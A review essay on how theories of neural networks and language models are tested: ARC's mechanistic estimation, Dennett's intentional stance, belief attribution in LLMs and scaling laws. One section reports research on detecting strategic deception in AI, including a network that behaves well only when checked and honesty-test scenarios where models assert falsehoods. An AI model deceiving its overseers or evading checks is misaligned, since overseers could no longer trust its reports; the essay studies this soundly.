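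A trained network will not match this description exactly, so the prover also has to examine the weights that encode the 113 numbers and the units that combine them, and bound the effect of everything the pointers leave out. If that effect always shifts the gap between two scores by less than 0.17, the two-pointer network will always be right. With one pointer, a shift of 0.0016 could produce a wrong answer.

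Gross and colleagues found such limits hard to get. When they simplified several parts of a network at once and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors don't build up from one layer to the next. An accurate explanation can therefore get a bad score. A true explanation can also score badly if the system is complicated. For example, a network that stored a table would have no short proof, so the correct theory of it would do as badly as a copy. The lack of a short proof with a tight guarantee is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, though having one is good evidence for it.

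### Estimates that compete with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has made this its main project. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to sample, running it on *N* random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error of that average is proportional to 1/*N*, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

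The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses sampling as the baseline that an explanation of a network should match. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The Center hopes that the estimates would be much more accurate than sampling for trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. It would take around 10¹⁸ random runs to observe a catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results.

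The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that the algorithm may not rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a network takes 20-digit binary inputs and, judging by its structure, should have an average output of 0. It outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, so sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm with no further explanation counts the rest of the 1,048,576 possible inputs as 0 and returns about 0.0001. If the network does output 1 on every input, the Center expects there to be a short reason, which the explanation should supply.

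This rule contrasts with the argument that a theory must predict, which treats success on unseen cases as the main reason to trust a theory on further ones. The Alignment Research Center distrusts that inference because training might produce a network that behaves well whenever anyone checks. But the rule is still imprecise, and one of the Center's researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

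An explanation could also give a good estimate just by containing the answer. To prevent this, the principle requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. There are too many possible questions for a short explanation to list the answers. The principle allows an explanation to be as incomprehensible to humans as the network's weights. In *AlgZoo*, the Center even equates an explanation of a trained model with a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Many people would want more from an explanation, since they could have an excellent estimate of the loss and still not know how the model works.

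The Center's strongest results so far concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, stacks of layers in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts from the known distribution of inputs, calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the first layer's activations, uses those to calculate the second layer's, and so on to the output. It can also track more complicated statistics of the same family, called cumulants, which makes it more accurate but requires more computation.

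For comparison, Wu and colleagues computed near-exact averages from about 17 billion samples per network. With 256 units in each layer and equal computation, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, at least for a simplified class of networks, their methods regain the advantage at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough.

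The method did particularly well on rare events. With about as much compute as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs to within 30%. Someone who drew 5,695 samples instead would most likely never see such an event, and guessing a probability of zero would be more accurate than relying on the samples.

But a network with random weights has not learned anything, so there is no cognition in it to explain. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, and they expect a solution to need the record of the training. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) reported that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult even for trained networks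 with dozens to hundreds of weights, which do jobs such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, but again for random networks.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

A network can also make the predictions itself, and people may then disagree about whether its success amounts to a theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, the network's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999.

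Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained the network a little further to output forces, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its outputs. On five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Three of the five did not include distance. When a comparison model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law every time.

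In a broader version of the test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on those same masses, positions and velocities. The network gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. They conclude that it behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in networks that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

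The comparison on forces is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions lacks information that the comparison model had. That wouldn't explain why distance is missing from the formulas, though. More generally, further training changes a network, so a failure afterwards is only indirect evidence of how it predicted orbits before.

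Even so, the experiment shows how prediction can test a theory of machine cognition. The theory that the network applies Newton's laws fits everything the network did with orbits, and anyone who had seen only those results might well have believed it. But the theory made a wrong prediction as soon as the network had a new task, and the researchers found that out without needing to look inside the network. Whether the network itself amounts to a theory of planets is a separate question. Kepler's laws also predicted orbits without any account of force, and astronomers rightly counted them as a discovery. Unlike the network, though, Kepler's laws can be stated in three sentences that a person can work with.

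### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists are having much the same argument about people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model further on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what people will choose in any experiment that can be described in words. It predicted individual responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by some of its critics, repeats that figure.

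Centaur also does well on participants and tasks that were not in its training data, and it reproduces some human limitations. In one study, people guessed other players' moves in four economic games more accurately when those players were human than when they were artificial agents whose moves had matching statistics. On the same task, Centaur was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about the artificial agents.

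Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, recalls that Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 preprint, then toned this down in the *Nature* version. He thinks the approach leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves cognition out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that researchers who compare only outputs may judge a system that thinks and one that doesn't to be equivalent, which was also the point of Block's lookup table. It argues that Binz and colleagues should argue for their assumption that performing like a mind is enough, whatever produces the performance. It adds that they can't defend this assumption by likening neural networks to brains, because the two differ in fundamental ways.

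In the published paper, Binz and colleagues give part of an answer. They call a model that predicts behaviour in a wide range of settings a first step towards a unified theory, and say Centaur has "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories". The second claim is about usefulness, and it can be true even if nothing inside Centaur resembles human thought. If Centaur predicts people's choices in a task better than a psychologist's theory does, the psychologist learns that those choices contain a regularity the theory misses, and can look for it.

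The criticism is much stronger against the preprint's claim, because 159 wins out of 160 show that Centaur predicts choices well, but not whether it reaches them the way people do. Settling that requires explaining both a large language model and a person.

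## Crediting a model with beliefs because that predicts what it does

People can predict what others will do without a detailed model of their brains. They expect a man who sees a brick flying at his head to duck, because he believes it is about to hit him and doesn't want it to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The predictor treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

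In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared this with two other stances. From the physical stance, a predictor would trace the light from the brick to the eye and the chemical signals from the eye to the muscles, which nobody can do in practice. From the design stance, a predictor relies on what a thing's parts are for, for example by expecting an alarm clock to ring at the time its owner set. Physical predictions are the most reliable where people can make them. Intentional predictions are wrong more often but take very little work.

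### When a pattern is real

Even if talk of beliefs predicts what people do, beliefs might only be a convenient fiction. Dennett approached the question through a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones along each row, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A sender who notices the bars can instead send the rule for drawing them, with a list of any dots that break it. Identifying each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits. The rule saves nothing if a random half of the dots are wrong.

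On Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has found that description. Labelling the 900-dot picture "F" doesn't count as a short description, because a labelling system would need a different name for every possible arrangement of the dots, and most of the names would be about as long as the full record.

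His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" travels diagonally, and an "eater" can destroy it in four steps. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a computer out of such objects, and this computer could play chess.

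Someone who knows only the rule of the Game of Life would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the next move of a chess computer built in it. Someone who recognises the pattern as a chess player can predict the move with far less computation by looking for a good one. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. A copy of a neural network can also be used to predict what the network does, but running the copy takes as much computation as running the original.

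Dennett held that beliefs are real in the way these patterns are. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which help us calculate how an object will move even though they are not physical parts of it. He declined to say whether this made him a realist or an instrumentalist.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the pattern in people's behaviour must come from a similar pattern in the brain, where he took beliefs to be sentences in an inner language. Dennett replied that order can appear without a matching process behind it. He made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots most thickly around five positions, then repeatedly picking three dots in a vertical line and giving all three the majority colour. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step drew an edge.

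### Interpretationism and Block's machine

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 definition of interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder quote, makes successful prediction both necessary and sufficient for belief. The prediction has to come from the hypothesis that the system is rational. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt a graded version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps people predict what the system does, and neither version requires examining the system's internals.

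Ned Block's lookup table is an objection to the "if". *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Block first made the opposing view as strong as he could. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. It impressed his secretary so much that she asked him to leave the room while she used it. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

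Block's machine meets this definition. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of a certain length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. Anyone who credits the machine with beliefs will predict its replies about as well as they would predict a person's. Yet Block thought it had no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

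Block thought that many kinds of processing could produce intelligence, including kinds unlike our own, but that looking up the answer could not. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Smith and colleagues point out that storing GPT-3's outputs for every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, and the usual estimate for atoms is around 10⁸⁰. A real system that converses well on any subject is therefore doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This makes good prediction strong evidence against a pure table, but it doesn't fix the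 definition of belief, which has to be correct for possible machines as well as real ones.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, makes it unintelligent. He compared it to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. The comparison is persuasive about the suitor, but it seems to depend on where the words come from, which a listener can't tell from the words alone.

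An interpretationist can also accept that the machine has beliefs. Its replies show the pattern Dennett described, and on his criterion it doesn't matter what produced them. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who shares Block's judgment of the case.

### What a belief inside a model would have to be

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs in a model's activations. They accept that many accounts of belief do not require an inner representation, but they think the evidence about language models is unusual. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking them to choose one and offering a dollar if it happens. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and change any of its activations, and can restart it with no memory of the last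 attempt.

They hope to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence. They set four requirements, which a tag can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate, mostly marking true sentences as true. It should be coherent, not marking both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works for different subjects. And the model must use it in producing its answers. Researchers often search for such a tag with a probe, a small separate model trained to read truth or falsehood from the activations. Without the requirement that the model use the tag, a probe could count as finding a belief when it had found only information that the model does not use.

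Some sceptics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might do the same because true information helps it predict text.

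Block's table has no such tag, so it fails their test. But a system can show a regular pattern without representing it. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if no part of the program stands for "discovered attack". Herrmann and Levinstein could agree, since their claim is practical. They think if language models turn out to have no representations that meet their requirements, describing the models as having beliefs probably won't be very useful.

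### One number and 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder measured how useful the description is, without examining any activations. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the party game Werewolf, where most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, it judges whether a certain player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges whether people in one condition would score higher on average than people in the other.

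The 16 outputs for each case are a numerical probability, two answers on five-step scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. In the medical cases, one decision is whether to screen the patient. The other 12 use three framings, each at four levels. For example, the model may be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 10%, offered a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not, or told that missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test. Anyone who wants the best expected result should make the same choice in all three.

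The main formula for a yes-or-no decision is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

Here *z* is the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and *p* is the probability that it says yes. *α* sets the model's general tendency to say yes, and *β*, which must be positive, sets how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Smolin and Wilder treat the model's stated probability as a noisy reading of *z*, which keeps *z* on the scale of probabilities. They fitted the formula's parameters on one group of cases and tested its predictions on another.

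To predict decisions in a framing the formula wasn't fitted on, they subtract ln(*τ* / (1 − *τ*)) from the logarithm on the right before multiplying by *β*. The threshold *τ* is the probability at which the request calls for a yes, such as 10% in the examples above. They then use the same *α* and *β* for every framing.

One patient in the study is a 70-year-old man with a body mass index of 24.4 and no reported diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Suppose a model recommends screening him at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33.3%. Its belief is then probably between 10% and 20%. Suppose also that *α* is 0 and *β* is 2. To get the odds that the model recommends screening, we divide the belief's odds by the threshold's odds and square the result. For a belief of 15% and a threshold of 10%, that is (0.176 / 0.111)², or about 2.5, which is a 72% chance.

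The chance of getting exactly these four answers is about 39% if the model's belief is 15%, and about 1% if it is 50%. An observer who settles on 15% can then predict how the model will respond to bets on the same patient.

| Gain if the patient has the disease (the loss is always 1 point) | Equivalent threshold | Predicted chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 5% | 92% |
| 9 points | 10% | 72% |
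| 4 points | 20% | 33% |
| 2 points | 33.3% | 11% |

A model that took the two-point bet and refused the 19-point one would count against the theory. The actual method averages the predictions over all possible values of *z*, giving more weight to values that are common among the cases and fit the observed answers.

### Why the formula has to be simple

The limits on the formula stop the hidden number from simply encoding the answers. Without them, an observer could write each of the 13 decisions as a digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and put the digits after a decimal point. A rule that reads the first digit for the first decision, the second for the second and so on would recover every answer, however erratic. But the number couldn't predict an answer the observer hasn't seen, because the missing digit could be either 1 or 0.

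The formula requires a stronger belief to make a yes more likely, so it cannot fit every pattern of answers equally well. If the model answered yes whenever its belief exceeded a fixed threshold for that question, varying the strength of a single belief could produce at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers to the 13 questions. Real choices don't follow thresholds so strictly, so the formula makes the other patterns unlikely rather than impossible. Smolin and Wilder also tried allowing two hidden numbers per case, or replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

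### How well it predicted

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The transfer tests are more impressive because the formula was fitted with less information. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two framings and predicted answers in the third, then did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the ordering was still close to perfect, and the formula accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Results for weaker models were significantly worse than before. Their answers also depended more on the wording, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing.

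With the best models, asking for a single probability gave an observer over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers.

A sceptic could object that *z* measures how ill the patient looks, which any competent reader of the profile would notice, so we might learn little from it about the particular model. Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly answers this. They had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation within a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Answers generally predicted other answers that followed the same piece better than they predicted answers that followed a different one. So *z* reflects something about the particular run as well as the patient. But the model can reread its reasoning, so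 these differences need not come from a lasting inner state.

The results support the claim that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They don't establish that the models have the kind of representation Herrmann and Levinstein require, because a table of a capable model's answers to these cases would get the same score. Smolin and Wilder leave the question of inner states open, but they suggest that a precise account of the behaviour would give researchers who study activations something definite to look for.

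### When a new context changes the belief

The formula would also predict a consistent liar's answers well. If a model gave all 16 answers as though a sick patient were healthy, its inferred belief that the patient was sick would be low and would predict every answer, whatever information the model had internally. This matters to researchers trying to build deception detectors, which are meant to warn people when an AI system is trying to mislead them.

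Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic deception, researchers need to know what the system believes and wants. For example, a dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

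Changing a language model's situation may also change what it believes. Researchers often find out what a model believes in a neutral context, then put it in a situation where it has a reason to lie, and count any contradiction as a lie. Smith and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

The model may treat the new context as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest, though a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely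 guessed this for prompts from real users.

Alternatively, the context may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, then said "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked about its identity. This request almost always brought back Gemini's usual identity after the MASK scenarios, but usually failed to after the Qwen prompt. It worked again when the prompt had told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so "I am Qwen" would have been false but honest.

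That conclusion is plausible but not secure. A model told to pretend has an explicit role to drop when asked to stop role-playing, but a model simply following the instruction "you are Qwen" may not treat that request as applying to it.

Such cases are hard to settle because inferring what something believes normally requires knowing both what it wants and what it does. People have a fair idea of what animals want, so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in conversation its only actions are its words. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it to reply with a single letter, and added that the right answer would help the user make a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct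 the user. The wrong letter looks like deception, but a model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

Dennett accepted that two interpreters might predict a person equally well over the years and still disagree about one crucial act. He thought there might then be no further fact about which of them had described the person's real beliefs. Someone who only needs predictions that are accurate on average can accept this, but a deception detector has to be right about the crucial act.

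Smith and colleagues accept that beliefs may be somewhat indeterminate, but think strategic deception can be identified in principle, as it can in some intelligent animals. They recommend studying models that act as well as talk, such as software agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it said. They also propose games in which lying helps a player win. If two players are equally good and only one has a lie detector, that player should win more than half the time if the detector is useful. This tests the detector without anyone having to decide which statements were lies. The game needs careful design, because in Werewolf, for example, a supposed lie detector could do well just by learning to recognise the werewolves.

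## Laws of training that predict without describing the computation

Before a company trains a large language model, it wants to know how well the model will perform. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, put the cost of the decisions that depend on this prediction in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A full trial run would cost as much as the real one.

A scaling law is a formula that uses small training runs to forecast the result of a much larger one. The forecast takes far less computation than training the larger model, and the formula doesn't describe anything the trained network computes. Scaling laws are therefore the strongest case within AI for judging a theory by its predictions alone.

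### A scaling law term by term

Most scaling laws predict a model's loss. For a language model, this is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

The best-known law comes from the work on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022:

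*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. Both are power laws, so multiplying *N* by ten divides the *N* term by the same factor however large the network already is.

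Researchers estimate the five constants by training many small models and choosing the values that best fit their losses. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, refitted the law to 240 of the original runs and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, a reader can forecast a large model's loss on a calculator.

| | Small model | Large model |
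|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Size term | 0.3572 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.3557 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 2.5301 | 1.9739 |

The large model takes about 4,900 times as much computation to train, and it raises the typical probability given to the right token from about 8% to 14%. The formula also implies that a developer with only 20 billion tokens can't bring the loss below 2.17 by making the model larger, so it would be better to find more text.

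The constants are less certain than the forecasts. DeepMind's own fit put the floor at about 1.69, yet its forecast for the large model is within 3% of the one in the table. The two fits differ much more in how far they place that model above the floor, and so in how much improvement remains possible. For a developer with 100 times as much computation, the best network is about 10.6 times as large under the refitted law, but about 8.1 times as large under the original.

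### Forecasts from GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this kind of forecast famous. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, in which loss depends only on the amount of computation, to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without any partial results from it, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction closely matched the result, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how much computation it used, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

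Newer forecasts are easier to check. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, registered a forecast of the final loss before training a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one of the smaller models in the series, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less computation than the run. Registering the forecast also addresses Lipton's worry about fudging.

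The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small networks trained on particle-physics data and used it to forecast the losses of five larger ones. The larger networks used up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit, and the forecasts were off by at most 0.66%.

Most of a large model's loss is the floor, so even a large increase in computation lowers the total only slightly. For the 70-billion-weight model in the table, doubling the computation would lower the predicted loss by only about 0.9%. A forecast error of 1% is about as large as that gain, so a forecast that is off by only 0.2% is much more impressive than one that is off by 1%.

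The choice of formula affects how accurately a training law predicts. *Skaling* (2026) fits several laws to training runs that used less compute, then tests them on 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, and the Chinchilla formula's error was 3.9 times as large. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate when the balance between network size and amount of training text was close to optimal, which is where a developer would most want it to be right.

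Forecasts also become less certain the further they extend beyond the small runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that this distance magnifies an error in the exponent. If the exponent on computation is off by 0.02, the predicted gap above the floor is off by about 12% at 300 times the computation and about 20% at 10,000 times. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow at these distances.

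### What a loss forecast leaves out

A small change in a model's loss can make a large difference to the abilities people care about, such as writing a working program or solving a physics problem. Suppose a task requires 30 correct tokens in a row. Raising the model's accuracy on each token from 90% to 98% would raise its success rate on the task from about 4% to about 55%. Someone who watched only the success rate might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

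OpenAI tried to forecast an ability as well as the loss. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and divided all but the 15 hardest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecasts, which it registered before training finished, were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI also reported that simple extrapolation failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking, whatever its outcome. Among several earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on it than the smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

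Marin predicts test scores in two steps. It first forecasts a measure that changes smoothly, such as the probability a model gives to the correct choice, then converts this into a test score using a curve fitted to other models. In the smaller Marin models, the probabilities improve while scores are still near chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* takes a more direct approach and finds that a formula with two adjustable numbers describes accuracy well in models of up to 17 billion weights, provided the ratio of text to weights stays fixed.

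Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best scores that developers can expect from a given amount of computation. These limits were mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning. The exception is serious because a law fitted to older models would have misjudged an ability that many developers were trying to improve.

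An average can also conceal different trends. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) draws on 255 models trained for the study and reports that risky behaviours related to capability and influence increased with training, while adversarial ones did not.

Researchers can't tell from a loss forecast alone what abilities a model will have, but they can often forecast its scores on a test they already have. Nobody has shown that researchers can forecast an ability that no one has thought to test.

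### Carrying settings from a small network to a large one

These forecasts assume that developers have trained each model well. To do so, developers must choose good hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a scaling law predicts loss well at the best settings, but that no formula yet describes how the settings affect loss across model sizes. Developers therefore need a way to find good settings for a network that is too expensive to train twice.

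Copying the best settings from a small network to a large one often fails when the networks are set up in the standard way. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) increased the width of one kind of network (the number of units in each layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate gave very bad results on the large one.

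A toy network with one input, *n* hidden units and one output shows why. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight *u*, and the output is the sum of the units' results, each multiplied by a second weight *v*. If the input is 1, the output is the sum of the products *uv*.

1. At the start, the weights are random. Each *u* is about 1 in size and each *v* is about 1/√*n*. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel, and the output is about 1 in size at any width.
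2. A training step adds to each *v* a small multiple of its *u*, which we can call *θu*.
3. The output therefore changes by *θ* times the sum of all the *u*². Squares are never negative, so nothing cancels, and the change is about *θn*.

At the same learning rate, one step moves the output 32 times as far in a network with 8,192 units as in one with 256.

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects this by adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to the width. In the toy network, each *v* starts at about 1/*n*, and its learning rate is *n* times smaller, so one step changes the output by about *θ* at every width. The learning rate for *u* is *n* times larger, so those weights keep learning too. Similar rules for the layers of a real network make wide and narrow networks train in much the same way, so the best settings for one are close to the best for the other.

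Using μP, Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million weights, copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the version of GPT-3 of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large network, which is too little for even one trial run at full size. μP therefore passes both the predictive and engineering tests, because it predicts which settings will work and reduces the computation needed to find them.

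Under μP, settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data do not carry over from small models to large ones, and the evidence for transfer to deeper networks or longer training comes from experiments rather than from the theory. But good settings also make losses easier to forecast. *nanoLM* (2023) used μP to predict the loss of a 52-billion-weight model, early in its training, from models with at most 3.4 billion weights. In a similar experiment with the standard setup, the losses did not fit a power law well.

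The success of μP is weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Yang and colleagues argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across widths. But Graphcore Research's *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* describes a learning rate that carried over to networks 128 times as wide under the standard parametrization, with a different rule for scaling learning rates. The theory also concerns infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why transfer works so well at the widths people use.

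### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want to build results like these into a science of training, which they call learning mechanics. They think it should be fundamental, meaning that its claims follow from a basic description of how networks train. It should also be mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "comprehensive" they mean that one theory should cover training, internal representations and final weights, but not every detail of them. By "humble" they mean that its limits should be clear, and they expect it to fail for many small or specially built networks.

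They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, a network in which every layer is linear learns the strongest patterns in its data first.
- Infinitely large networks are often easier to analyse than finite ones, as a gas is easier to analyse if one assumes infinitely many particles. In very wide networks, the scale of the starting weights determines whether internal representations adapt to the data or hardly change.
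- Simple formulas describe some overall quantities, as scaling laws do for loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters, as they did for width and learning rate in μP.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Claims that networks also develop similar internal representations depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

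Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would then be its psychology. They hope learning mechanics will help interpretability researchers define terms such as "feature", which still lacks an agreed mathematical definition, and explain how the mechanisms they find develop during training. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as the rotations in networks that do modular addition.

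The comparison also shows a limit of learning mechanics. A theory of average behaviour during training will not reveal the algorithm in a particular network, just as a biologist cannot work out how a kidney functions from the laws of motion. Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users would need a biology or psychology of models.

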